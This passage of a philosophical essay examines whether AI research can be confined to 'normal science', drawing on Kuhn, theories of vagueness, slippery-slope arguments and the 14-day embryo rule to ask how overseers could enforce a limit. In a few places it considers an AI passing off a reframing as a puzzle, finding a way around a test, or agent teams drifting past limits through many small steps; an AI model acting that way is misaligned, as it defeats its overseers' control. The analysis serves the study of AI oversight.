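The first condition is the most promising for a rule about AI, because an overseer can often check it as soon as there is a written proposal. In 1543 a careful reader of Copernicus could see that he had put the earth among the planets. An overseer could check whether each paper an AI produces moves anything from one accepted kind to another, and the answer would usually be yes or no. But many such moves are trivial. When the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped being one, but the rest of astronomy stayed much as it was. So a rule would have to be based partly on how much a proposal reorganizes, which is a matter of degree. The test also misses some cases. Politi points out that concepts such as mass and force look more like connected points in a network than kinds in a hierarchy, which makes the change from Newton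 to Einstein hard to describe as a new taxonomy.

An overseer who has to approve projects before they start has a harder job, because a normal puzzle can lead to a revolutionary theory. Kuhn called Niels Bohr's theory of the light given off by hydrogen revolutionary, but he considered the puzzle Bohr began with entirely normal. Bohr wanted to improve the approximations in a paper on how charged particles lose energy as they pass through matter. He found that Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom was mechanically unstable, stabilized it with a device like Max Planck's quantum, and only afterwards turned to the spectrum of hydrogen. Finished papers can mislead too. The historian L. Pearce Williams, in Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, noted that Michael Faraday's publications on electricity in the 1830s look like exemplary puzzle-solving, with each step following from the last. His diary and letters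 show that he had been testing fundamental hypotheses about matter and force since 1821. Someone who read only an AI's papers could likewise mistake tests of fundamental hypotheses for puzzle-solving.

Overseers could try to measure disappointment by asking scientists, but disappointment comes in degrees and may not exist until the new theory does. Few people saw Ptolemy's stipulation about Mercury and Venus as a defect until they could compare it with Copernicus's explanation, and discontent grew further when Galileo found that Venus has phases like the moon's. Kuhn thought that a crisis usually precedes a revolution but isn't strictly necessary. Since Wray requires all three conditions, a rule based on them would perversely let an AI reorganize the concepts of any field whose scientists were content, because that would not count as a revolution.

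The third condition is the hardest to apply in time, because when a proposal appears, nobody can know whether shared standards will settle the argument over it. In astronomy it took generations to find out. The condition is also partly a matter of degree, since the two sides in astronomy shared some standards and disagreed about others.

Finally, a revolution in Wray's sense has to succeed. An AI could abandon the accepted framework and work for years in its own, as Brahe did, but this would be a revolution only if a research community followed it. A rule written in Wray's terms would therefore limit what scientists accept from an AI, but not the frameworks the AI could think in. If, as in premise 1, the danger lies in thinking that remakes frameworks, the rule would apply only after that thinking had been done.

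## What follows when a distinction has no sharp boundary

If Toulmin was right that novelty in science is a matter of degree, defenders of the confinement plan cannot rely on a natural gap between puzzle-solving and framework change. How much this weakens the plan depends on whether a rule is impossible without such a gap. The sorites argument is the most rigorous attempt to show that it is.

### The formal argument

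Return to the series of projects that starts with measuring the gravitational constant, and let the overthrow of phlogiston be p₁₀₀₀. Write N(p) for "project p is normal science". In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* calls the conditional sorites, the continuum objection becomes:

1. N(p₀).
2. If N(p₀), then N(p₁).
3. If N(p₁), then N(p₂).
4. And so on, through 1,000 conditionals.
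5. Therefore N(p₁₀₀₀).

The tolerance premise packs the thousand conditionals into one: for every n, if N(pₙ), then N(pₙ₊₁). Mathematical induction then gives the same conclusion.

But equally good logic proves the opposite of the objector's conclusion. Everyone agrees that p₀ is normal science and p₁₀₀₀ is not. So there must be a first project in the series that is not normal, and the line falls between it and the project before it. Anyone who relies on the objector's argument to deny that there is a line has to explain what is wrong with this one.

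The objector needs only one smooth path from p₀ to p₁₀₀₀, not a ranking of all science, so the series can work even if novelty has more than one dimension. It may have several. People can't always say which of two reddish patches is redder if they differ in both hue and brightness, and it similarly isn't obvious whether the discovery of X-rays was more novel than Ohm's law.

### How theories of vagueness block the argument

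The main diagnoses of what is wrong with the sorites argument suggest different advice for someone writing a rule.

Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. On this view, one project in the series is the last normal one, so one of the conditionals is false. The way people use the phrase "normal science" determines where the boundary falls, but nobody knows the whole pattern of use or how it fixes the boundary. Even epistemicists admit that this is counterintuitive, since it implies that readers of Kuhn have settled, without noticing, whether p₄₁₂ is normal.

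Williamson also argues that people can know that a word applies to a case only if it also applies to slightly different cases. An epistemicist would therefore advise that the rule permit a project only if it would still count as normal science even if it were somewhat more novel than it looks.

Supervaluationists, following Kit Fine, think usage leaves the boundary undecided. A vague word has many acceptable sharpenings, or ways of making it precise, and a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. Suppose "normal science" had just three acceptable sharpenings, which put the last normal project at p₄₀₀, p₅₀₀ and p₆₀₀. Then "p₃₀₀ is normal" is true, and "p₄₅₀ is normal" is neither true nor false. "Some project is the last normal one" is true because it holds on every sharpening, although no particular project can truly be called the last. The tolerance premise is therefore false, even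 though no single conditional is. Critics find it odd that there can be a last normal project when no particular project is the last. A supervaluationist would tell the rule-writer to pick any acceptable sharpening and not to worry that it is the wrong one.

Degree theorists hold that truth comes in degrees. Let "pₙ is normal science" be true to degree 1 − n/1,000, so that it is completely true for p₀, half true for p₅₀₀ and completely false for p₁₀₀₀. Under a standard rule from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, a conditional falls short of complete truth by the amount its "then" part is less true than its "if" part. Each of the 1,000 conditionals falls short by 0.001, so each is true to degree 0.999, and someone who accepts any one of them is almost entirely right.

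But the shortfalls add up. After 100 steps, the argument guarantees only that its conclusion is true to degree 0.9 or more, and after 500 steps, 0.5 or more. After 1,000 steps the guaranteed minimum is 1 − (1,000 × 0.001) = 0, so the conclusion can be completely false even though every premise is almost completely true.

A standard complaint against degree theories is that nobody has a principled way to decide whether a project is normal to degree 0.62 or 0.64. This doesn't undermine the diagnosis, since any set of small shortfalls that sums to 1 has the same effect. A degree theorist would advise increasing scrutiny with novelty instead of switching from full permission to a ban. But overseers must eventually either let a project run or stop it, and they still need a threshold for that decision.

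Contextualists hold that the boundary of a vague word moves with the context. Delia Graff Fara, who combined this idea with epistemicism, gave the example of someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard. Two trees of nearly the same height are not worth telling apart for this purpose, so while the buyer is comparing them, either both are tall or neither is. Because the boundary never falls between the two things a person is looking at, every conditional in the series seems true when someone considers it.

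If overseers compare each new project only with the one they approved last, they will never find a point at which to refuse one. A contextualist would advise them to compare every project with the same few reference cases, such as Cavendish's measurement.

Diana Raffman's theory gives the rule-writer the most freedom. She considers a series of ages that runs from 90, which is clearly old, down to 50, which is not. Speakers have to stop applying "old" somewhere, and they may stop at 70, 67 or 65. Each of these stopping places is arbitrary, and nobody who stops at one can say that stopping at another is a mistake. But a speaker who still calls people old at 50 has made a mistake. On this view, a rule-writer may choose any permissible stopping place, and writing it into the rule gives it an authority it lacks in ordinary speech.

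A few philosophers, including Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler, have accepted the paradox's conclusion and argued that words like "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing. If an objector argued in the same way that no research is normal science, that reasoning would also show that nothing is dangerous, which would remove the reason for having a plan.

### Three meanings of "there is no line"

Someone who says that there is no line between normal science and framework change could mean any of these:

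1. The two do not really differ.
2. They differ, but no exact point separates them.
3. Nobody can agree on a dividing point and make researchers and AI systems keep to it.

Intermediate cases between normal and revolutionary science do not show that there is no difference between the two. Logic textbooks call the mistake of denying a difference between two things because a continuum connects them the argument of the beard. Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, traces the textbook discussions back to Robert Thouless, who described the fallacy in 1930. Lavoisier's chemistry changed scientists' concepts in a way that measuring the gravitational constant more precisely did not, and this remains true however many projects fall between them.

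There is probably no exact point that separates normal from revolutionary science, since only epistemicists deny this outright. But that is not much of a problem for a rule, because the people who write it can stipulate a point, as legislators do with speed limits. The objector's own tolerance premise, that neighboring projects hardly differ, implies that putting the line one project too far along hardly matters. The objector therefore cannot easily claim that such a small error would be a disaster.

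The exact position of the line around normal science could matter a great deal, because harm may not rise as smoothly as novelty does. A project only slightly more novel than another might produce a far more dangerous result. That would be a reason to base the line more on the danger of the results and less on novelty.

The vagueness of a distinction does not determine whether people can agree on a line and enforce it, which is a practical question. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes how a middle position can collapse because it is too burdensome to apply. His example is the rule in American law that free speech does not protect obscenity. The Supreme Court once came within one vote of abandoning that rule, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to administer.

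The obscenity rule survived, so a blurred standard can last, but the vote was close enough to worry anyone who wants to rely on one. Kuhn admitted that he usually could not say whether a given development was normal or revolutionary. That is a bad sign for the plan, though he was applying a historian's test rather than a stipulated line. Giving the same proposals to independent reviewers and counting how often they agree would provide better evidence. It would also help to know how much the reviews cost, and how easily a developer or an AI could pass off a reframing as a puzzle.

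### Logical and causal slopes

An objector can concede that the sorites argument fails and still predict that permitting small reframings will lead to large ones. This prediction is about what people will do, whereas the sorites argument is about how a word applies. The two are easy to confuse because people call both slippery slopes. Walton sorted slippery-slope arguments by whether they depend on causes, precedents, the vagueness of a concept, or a mixture of these.

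In his 2015 paper he gave a basic form for such arguments. An agent is considering a first action, A₀, which would lead to A₁, then A₂, and eventually to a catastrophe, Aₙ. The sequence has a gray zone somewhere in the middle. The agent can stop at any time before reaching it, but will lose control at some unpredictable point inside it and have to continue to the end. The agent should therefore not take the first step.

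Walton gives the example of a father who warns his daughter not to try heroin. She could stop after the first dose, and perhaps after the tenth. But her body would adjust to the drug, withdrawal would make stopping harder, and nobody could tell her in advance which dose would be the last one she took freely. Walton calls the forces that push the agent along "drivers".

The vagueness of "normal science" could create a gray zone, but it does not explain why overseers would lose control there. The objector needs to identify a cause, and there are some plausible candidates. Reviewers may treat each approval as a precedent for the next. A laboratory that has built a year's work on a revised definition will find it hard to go back. The reasons given for approvals can also weaken control. Rizzo and Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that actions in law and public policy usually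 need a justification. Reviewers who approved one reframing because it improved predictions have accepted a reason that may apply equally well to a much larger reframing.

Predictions that small reframings will lead to big ones are guesses about how institutions behave, and the objector has to support them. When Britain became the first country to allow the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, in February 2015, critics called it the first step toward designer babies. *The Economist* replied that approving one procedure does not automatically mean approving others. Walton judged that the exchange would remain a stalemate until the critics filled in the steps between. An objector who offers only the prediction is in the same position as those critics.

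A causal slippery slope does not need a vague boundary. Walton discusses the prediction that if the United Kingdom adopted voluntary identity cards, they would become compulsory. "Voluntary" and "compulsory" are easy to tell apart, yet the psychologists who used the example thought the prediction extremely likely to come true. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defines a slippery slope without mentioning vagueness, as any situation in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will make a decision you oppose. So a perfectly sharp definition of framework change would answer the sorites argument but could still leave overseers on a slippery slope.

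### The self-torturer

Unlike the heroin user in Walton's case, who loses control, the man in Quinn's (1990) *The puzzle of the self-torturer* keeps full control and still ends up badly off. He agrees to wear a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may try out and compare the settings, after which the dial returns to where it was. He may then stay put or accept $10,000 to move up one setting, but he may never move back down.

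He cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next, so each week he has a clear reason to advance. But settings far enough apart do feel different, and the highest ones are agonizing. If he takes every offer, he will have $10 million and will gladly give it all up to return to 0. His preferences are circular, because he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000.

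An overseer who approves reframings one at a time could be in a similar position. Each approval might bring a benefit without noticeable harm, and the overseer might still regret their combined effect. The next section is about whether small reframings in science do add up this way.

One response is that neighboring settings only seem equally painful. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that the man describes his pain many times at each setting. Since the lowest and highest settings feel different, he must describe some neighboring settings differently on average. He might call one "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next one 4 percent. He should conclude that the second probably hurts slightly more, and at some point another $10,000 will no longer be worth the added pain. This gives overseers a reason to gather statistics on many steps instead of trusting their impression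 of each one.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, argue that in some cases no measurement could reveal where an activity stops being worth continuing. They give smoking as an example. Suppose that each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, with no gradual damage to the lungs. The thousandth cigarette is then exactly as risky as the first. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000 at every step, the chance of disaster over 1,000 steps would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If the danger of reframing is like this, limiting how novel each step may be will not contain it, and overseers would also need to limit the number of steps.

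A common lesson from Quinn's puzzle is that the man should choose a stopping point beforehand and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman defends this with a case in which the man plans to stop at setting 25 but feels like going on when he gets there. If he abandons his plan now, Bratman argues, he has little reason to think he will keep any later plan, so he should expect to slide all the way to 1,000 and regret it.

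Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he might go on to 26 and stop there. He would then have more money than he planned and pain that he could not distinguish from the pain he had accepted, so the extra step does not seem irrational. Bratman's argument assumes that he must either keep to the plan or go all the way to 1,000, but a rational person could stop at 30 because 1,000 is plainly unacceptable. The same objection applies to Duncan Macintosh's suggestion of choosing the stopping point at random from the safe region.

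Their own view is that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if none of the choices in it is. Someone with a memo to write can always browse the web for one more second and still finish, but can't do so forever. Most people get back to work without choosing the exact second in advance. On this view, rationality requires only that the self-torturer stop somewhere acceptable.

I find this persuasive about the man with the dial.

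Quinn's self-torturer knows what every setting feels like, bears all the pain himself and can stop whenever he likes. Overseers of an AI can't try out the later settings first, and they share the decision with people who may profit from the next step. Bratman's prediction that one exception will lead to another then applies to an organization under pressure, and it can be right even if a rational individual would have stopped at setting 26. A limit set in advance has a practical advantage here because anyone can see when somebody has broken it, whereas "stop somewhere acceptable" gives reviewers no definite point at which to refuse.

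## Whether many small reframings add up to a change of framework

An overseer who approves reframings one at a time is in the self-torturer's position only if small steps in science add up to a change of framework. They could do so in two ways. Scientists can replace a framework one part at a time, so that each change looks modest. They can also work within a framework so precisely that it breaks down.

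### Replacing the parts one by one

In *Science and Values* (1984), Larry Laudan divided what scientists share into theories about what the world contains, methods for testing those theories, and aims, meaning the kind of knowledge scientists want. He read Kuhn as holding that a change in one of these forces changes in the others. Laudan argued instead for piecemeal replacement, in which any of them can change while the rest stay the same and supply the reasons for the change. Suppes (1986), in *Review of Larry Laudan, Science and Values*, describes the three levels as continually adjusting to one another.

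A complete replacement could run like this:

| Stage | Theories | Methods | Aims | Reason for the latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T₁ | M₁ | A₁ | |
| 1 | T₂ | M₁ | A₁ | T₂ passes the old tests better than T₁ |
| 2 | T₂ | M₂ | A₁ | If T₂ is true, M₂ serves the old aims better |
| 3 | T₂ | M₂ | A₂ | T₂ and M₂ show that nobody can achieve A₁ |

Each stage shares two of its three parts with the stage before, and scientists have a good reason for every change, but stage 3 shares no parts with stage 0. Laudan allowed more than one part to change at a time. *Analysis of the Prevailing Views Regarding the Nature of Theory-Change* (Martinez 2018) takes from him a sequence in which theories change first, and then methods and aims change together.

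Laudan's best-known case is about what counts as proof. Newton's followers accepted only generalizations from observation, and credited this rule with saving physics from Descartes's empty speculation. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, scientists increasingly wanted to explain electrical, chemical and magnetic phenomena, and the most successful explanations involved invisible fluids called ethers, which nobody could infer by generalizing from observations. Georges Lesage and others therefore defended a second route to knowledge, the method of hypothesis, in which scientists guess at a hidden cause and check its consequences. The ether theorists kept Newton's results but widened the standard of proof. Doppelt (2006), in the encyclopedia entry *Scientific Revolutions*, stresses that they neither practiced ordinary Newtonian science nor broke with it.

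According to Martinez, Laudan held that scientists also changed their aims in the late nineteenth century, giving up on infallible knowledge and settling for highly probable knowledge. By then the ether theories that had motivated the new method were losing support or already abandoned, but inferring the existence of things nobody can see had become a normal part of science.

The history departs from the table at stage 1, where the new theory is supposed to pass the old tests. The ether theories failed those tests, but scientists kept the theories because they explained things that scientists had come to care about, and then changed the tests. This is a worrying precedent for anyone who lets an AI revise standards as well as theories, because an AI could justify a new standard by pointing to results that only the new standard counts as successes.

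The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held the ether theories to Newton's original standard, as a strict overseer would, and concluded that they were not knowledge. He was right about those ethers, but the same standard, applied just as strictly, would have ruled out atoms for most of the nineteenth century. Judging every step against a fixed starting point prevents drift but can also prevent some of the best science.

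Suppes and Martinez criticize Laudan's evidence. Suppes sympathizes with the general view and finds much of the argument sound, but complains that the book's many short lists of historical examples are not serious history or philosophy of science. He wanted either quantitative data or in-depth case studies. Martinez points out that even if every past change had been piecemeal, the next one might not be. This is a fair objection to Laudan's claims about science in general, but it does not help the confinement plan. An overseer could probably see theories, methods and aims all change at once. The plan's difficulty is with gradual replacement, which is a problem for it even if it is only possible.

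Laudan also made it hard to say when a replacement is complete. In his 1977 book, he counted physicists as Newtonians even after they had dropped Newton's requirement that all matter have inertial mass. Absolute space and time were part of the core of Newtonian physics in the eighteenth century but not a century later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes the line between changing a tradition and replacing it look arbitrary. The philosopher Imre Lakatos avoided the problem by giving each research program a hard core that its members never touch. If Laudan is right that real traditions have no such core, overseers can't find one in a field's history and would have to choose which parts an AI must leave alone.

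### How puzzle-solving ends a framework

Kuhn's account gives a reason to expect frameworks to change even if nobody reframes anything on purpose, because precise work within a framework exposes the anomalies that can end it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kuhn said little about where the replacement theory comes from. He described how attempts to solve a severe anomaly move further and further from the accepted model solutions until early forms of a new theory appear.

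Kuhn later allowed that a change of framework could be very gradual. He had compared revolutions to a gestalt switch, in which a drawing of a duck suddenly looks like a rabbit. In 1989 he wrote that applying this comparison to a whole community had left no room for "the microprocesses by which the change is achieved". A historian reading backward meets the whole change at once, but the scientists involved may have made a series of minor adjustments.

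Max Planck's work on heat radiation in 1900 is a good test, because it began as a puzzle and led to quantum theory. The colors of the light from a small hole in a closed oven depend only on the oven's temperature, and physicists wanted a formula for how much energy the light carries at each frequency. Planck already had a derivation of the accepted formula, which Wilhelm Wien had proposed, but by October 1900 careful measurements at a standards laboratory in Berlin showed that it failed at long wavelengths. Planck found a formula that fitted all the data and spent the next two months looking for a derivation.

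He imagined the walls of the oven as N tiny oscillators sharing a total energy E. To count the ways of sharing it, he divided E into P equal elements of size ε, which gives

W = (N + P − 1)! / ((N − 1)! P!)

possible distributions. Ludwig Boltzmann had introduced this kind of counting into the theory of gases in 1877. From W, Planck obtained the average energy of an oscillator at temperature T:

U = ε / (e^(ε/kT) − 1),

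where k is a constant. To agree with what physicists already knew about how the spectrum shifts with temperature, ε had to be proportional to the frequency ν, so Planck set ε = hν.

Boltzmann had used energy elements as a counting device and let their size shrink to zero at the end of the calculation. If Planck had done the same, an oscillator's average energy U would have become kT at every frequency, as classical physics implies, which contradicts the measurements. Planck's formula works only if h stays above zero. One of the largest changes in physics therefore began with Planck using a familiar technique and leaving out its last step.

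Historians disagree about how Planck understood his derivation of 1900. In the traditional reading, which Martin Klein defended, it already restricted the oscillators to separate energy levels, although Planck did not appreciate how much this changed. Kuhn argued in a 1978 book on black-body theory that Planck still thought of the oscillators' energy as continuous and divided it up only in order to count. As one piece of evidence, Planck wrote that if E divided by ε is not a whole number, one should take a whole number near it. This rounding would be odd if a law of nature limited the energy to whole multiples of ε. In Kuhn's reading, Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest recognized the break around 1906, and Planck accepted it about two years later. Other historians think that Planck simply did not commit himself.

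None of these readings would reassure an overseer. If Kuhn was right, Planck would have sincerely described his step as ordinary puzzle-solving. If Klein was right, Planck took a large step without knowing how large it was. Most physicists at the time used his formula and paid little attention to its derivation.

An AI could also help end a framework without reframing anything. Suppose it only makes measurements and computes predictions, but does so a thousand times faster than people can. It would find anomalies faster, and human scientists might then replace the framework in response. Whether this defeats the confinement plan depends on the plan's purpose. The plan succeeds if it is meant to stop AIs from thinking in ways that remake frameworks, but it fails if it is meant to keep the world from changing faster than people can manage, even though the AI obeyed the rule.

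### The descent of the inverse-square law

Newton's inverse-square law of gravity was part of one of the most famous framework changes in science. In Lakatos and Musgrave's volume, John Watkins used the earlier ideas that led to the law to argue that frameworks do not arrive all at once.

In 1604 Johannes Kepler showed that light weakens with the square of the distance from its source. Five years later he proposed that the sun pushes the planets around with a force, but he thought this force spread out only in the plane of their orbits and so weakened in inverse proportion to distance. In 1645 Ismaël Boulliau, who didn't believe such a force existed, objected that if it did, it should weaken as light does. In the 1660s Newton worked out how strong a pull would keep a planet on a circular path. A planet at distance r that takes time T to go around needs a pull proportional to r/T². Kepler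 had found that T² is proportional to r³, so the pull is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². Robert Hooke suggested the same rule to Newton in a letter of January 1680, and Newton published the *Principia* in 1687.

The formula developed through modest changes to earlier versions. But none of Newton's predecessors had his claim that every piece of matter in the universe attracts every other, or the laws of motion that gave "force" its new meaning. The case supports Watkins against the view that frameworks appear overnight, but it is weaker evidence that small steps are enough, since at least one of the steps was very large.

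The later history of Newton's law of gravitation shows small steps leading nowhere. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than the law predicts, by an amount now put at 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that the discrepancy would disappear if the exponent in the law were 2.00000016 instead of 2. This very small reframing fitted Mercury, but within about ten years Ernest Brown's calculations showed that it did not fit the moon. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a theory in which gravity is the curvature of space and time, and no series of adjustments to the exponent would have led to that theory.

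Einstein's main motive was also the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly, and his own earlier theory, in which nothing travels faster than light, rather than Mercury's orbit. This fits another of Watkins's objections to Kuhn, summarized by Edward (2024), that scientists have sometimes replaced a dominant theory that was under little pressure from anomalies. If so, counting anomalies would give overseers an unreliable warning.

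### An illustrative calculation

How far small reframings move a field depends mostly on whether they go in the same direction. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate this. In it, a framework is a point in space, and each reframing moves it by a step of length 1, the largest that the rule allows.

Forty one-unit steps in the same direction move the field 40 units, but forty in random directions mostly cancel out and typically move it √40 units, or about 6. The square of the total distance is the sum of the forty squared steps plus terms for how far each pair of steps agrees in direction, and those terms average zero when the directions are random.

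Real research probably falls between these extremes. Suppose that the steps scatter widely, but that on average each one gains 0.2 units in a particular direction. After N steps the average squared distance is N + 0.04 × N(N − 1), which gives these typical distances:

| Steps | Random directions | Slight lean (0.2 per step) | One direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 10 | 40 |
| 400 | 20 | 82 | 400 |
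| 4,000 | 63 | 802 | 4,000 |

After forty steps, a field whose steps lean in one direction is hard to tell from one whose steps are random. After 4,000, the leaning field has moved more than twelve times as far as the random one. A reviewer who looked at single steps would have little chance of noticing the lean, because each step is five times as long as the average gain per step in that direction.

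Every distance in the table keeps growing with the number of steps, so a cap on the size of each step doesn't limit how far a field can move. A cap of 10 units on the distance from a fixed baseline would stop the one-way field after ten steps, the leaning field after about forty and the random field after about a hundred. But nobody can enforce such a cap without a way to measure how far apart two frameworks are. The history above suggests that this is hard, since Hall's change to the exponent and Planck's omission of a final step both look tiny on paper.

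### Why steps often fail to add up

Much scientific work accumulates without changing the framework. Cavendish's experiment gave the gravitational constant to within about 1 percent, and physicists now know it to a few parts in 100,000. Two centuries of better measurements have not changed the concept of gravitational attraction in Newton's law. In the calculation, these steps have a length of almost zero.

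Accumulation can even make a framework harder to change. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* models science as a search for low ground. Each possible framework f has a cost C(f), which is higher if the framework leaves more phenomena unexplained, makes predictions harder to compute or obscures how nature works. Scientists move from their current framework to a slightly better one nearby:

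f(t+1) = f(t) − η∇C(f(t)),

where ∇C is the slope of the cost and η is how fast the community absorbs changes. The search stops at the bottom of whatever valley it started in, where no small change helps, even if there is a deeper valley beyond the next ridge.

According to the paper, several forces keep scientists in their valley. Graduate students spend years mastering existing methods and are reluctant to discard them. Reviewers trained in one formalism are skeptical of another, and funders want preliminary results, which are easier to get with established techniques. Mathematical tools also keep scientists there. Calculus suits smooth change, so scientists describe fluids as continuous though they consist of molecules, and the paper suggests that this may be part of why turbulence has been so hard to understand.

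The suggestion about turbulence is interesting but unproven, and the paper gives no way to measure C(f), so its claim that much better frameworks exist is hard to test. One of its examples also counts against its argument. The Cambridge establishment dismissed the engineer Frederick Lanchester's circulation theory of lift, which dates from 1894, partly because he was an outsider, but the British later accepted a German version of the theory.

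To add lock-in to the calculation, suppose that before each new step the field slides back a tenth of the way toward its starting point, because of training, peer review and the convenience of old tools. Random steps then typically leave it only about 2 units away, however many there are. Even steps that all point the same way take it no farther than 10 units. Where such a pull exists, a cap on step size is enough to prevent large drift, and the continuum objection is much weaker as a prediction.

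*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence on how AI affects this pull. It examines 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognize papers that used AI, and found about 311,000, or 0.75 percent. They used a second model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then drew equal samples of papers with and without AI and measured how much of the space each sample covered.

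The AI papers covered a 4.63 percent narrower range of topics. This narrowing appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of some two hundred subfields. The availability of data explained much of where scientists used AI, while funding and a topic's earlier impact explained little. Individual scientists had a strong incentive to use AI, since those who did published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations.

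Another result is more important for the question of accumulation. Citations between papers that cited the same earlier work were 22 percent less common when that work was AI research. Typically, many papers cited one popular result, but few built on one another. A field with this pattern will produce few long chains of reframings.

These findings do not show that AI caused the narrowing, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge, because scientists may choose AI for topics that were already crowded. Most of the papers also predate large language models. And AI has sometimes drawn scientists toward neglected topics. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins that nobody had worked out by experiment, basic research on those proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins whose structure was already known.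 This widened the range of topics within a framework, so it does not count as drift, but it shows that using AI does not have to narrow research.

### What makes accumulation likely, and what speeds it

Small reframings are most likely to add up to a change of framework when something keeps them going in the same direction. A stubborn anomaly can do this, as the radiation measurements did for Planck and his successors. So can a standard that scientists revise to fit their results, as with the ethers. Each reframing also has to start from the previous one, and the pressure to return to the old framework has to be weak.

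Teams of AI agents that build on one another's results could meet all of these conditions. Copies of the same model are likely to share its biases, whereas human scientists with different training and rival careers partly cancel out each other's. An agent has no years of graduate study to protect, and a designer who wants fast progress will have agents build directly on each other's output, which the papers in the citation study seldom did. Agents may also combine results that are harmless separately but not together, a problem that Benson-Tilsen raises about ideas. Yudkowsky suspects that shallow lessons can add up to deep ability in a single system, and a team that keeps a shared record could accumulate ability in a similar way.

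Drift depends on the number of steps, so faster research drifts further in the same time. In the illustrative calculation, a human field that takes 40 steps a year in random directions needs about 40 years to move 40 units. A hundred agents, each adding one step a day to a shared body of work, would cover the same distance in 16 days, or in about two days with the slight lean of 0.2 per step. Human scientists have usually had decades to notice that their framework was changing, argue about it and train students in the new one. For example, Planck's formula came a quarter of a century before a full quantum mechanics.

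Agents can also slow the accumulation of small reframings. If designers train them to imitate accepted work and reward them only for answers that pass a fixed test, they may be drawn more strongly to the starting framework than people are. This tendency weakens if the agents can change the test.

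## Drawing an enforceable limit on a continuum

One reply to the continuum objection is to accept that novelty comes in degrees and set a limit anyway. Legislators do this when they set a voting age, although people don't suddenly become wiser at eighteen. They choose an age that anyone can check and set it cautiously. Overseers of an AI could likewise pick a level of novelty well short of framework change and stop every project above it, accepting that many of those projects would have been harmless.

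To enforce a limit on a continuum, overseers have to measure novelty, or something that reliably correlates with it, before a project starts. The limit also has to hold under pressure from people who want to move it.

### Rules, standards and margins

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. "Do not exceed 30 miles an hour" is a rule, which a police officer can apply with a speed gun. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, which requires someone to judge afterwards what was reasonable. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that the main difference is when people do the work of deciding what the law requires. Lawmakers do it in advance for a rule, while courts do it case by case for a standard. A rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same kind of conduct happens very often.

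If AI agents propose thousands of projects a day, a rule would be more practical than a standard, which requires judgment in each case. "No framework change" is a standard, and a hard one to apply. A rule such as "No project may redefine any quantity on this list" would be easier to enforce, but it would miss every reframing that the people who wrote the list did not think of.

Any rule of this kind stops some harmless conduct and allows some harmful conduct. Adding a safety margin by moving the limit further from the danger allows fewer harmful projects but stops more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if the harm would be much worse than the lost research.

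Graded restrictions make a margin less burdensome. Overseers can require a report at one level of novelty and a full review at the next, and ban only projects at the top, instead of permitting everything below a single line and banning everything above it. This requires drawing more lines, but a mistake about most of them matters less, because a project on the wrong side only gets somewhat too much or too little scrutiny.

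### The 14-day limit on embryo research

A human embryo develops continuously, but in 1984 a UK government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep one alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilization. A US government ethics board had proposed the same limit in 1979. Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which also requires researchers to stop earlier if the primitive streak appears. The streak is the first visible sign that the embryo is organizing itself into a body.

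The committee had biological reasons for choosing a limit of around two weeks. Twins do not seem to form after that, so some people think a definite individual exists from then on, and the nervous system has not begun to develop by then. But according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the committee was clear that an embryo does not suddenly acquire moral status on day 14. Warnock (1985), in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy*, called the judgment "not utilitarian at all, but intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental".

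The committee could have used a test closer to its moral concerns, such as whether the embryo can feel pain. Warnock objected that a scientist could then keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which nobody would tolerate. Even a test based on the moral reason for a limit can be easy to satisfy in a way that defeats the limit's purpose. This matters for AI because a capable system looking for a way around a test might well find one.

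Warnock later credited the limit's success to its simplicity. In BioNews' *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14-day rule*, she said that a limit based on a stage of development would not have worked, whereas "everybody can count up to 14, and everybody can keep a record." She also thought the report would not have got through Parliament without a definite number of days. The 1990 Act does use a stage of development too, the appearance of the primitive streak, but this stage is unusually easy to check. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers can look for the streak repeatedly without disturbing the embryo.

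Besides the limit on days, the committee wanted a separate license for every research project. Applicants would have to show that their work was scientifically valid and that they could not do it without human embryos. Lay people as well as scientists would apply these standards, and inspectors would check on the laboratories. Keeping an embryo past 14 days would be a separate crime. Reviewers would therefore use their judgment about research within the limit, but would have no discretion to allow research beyond it.

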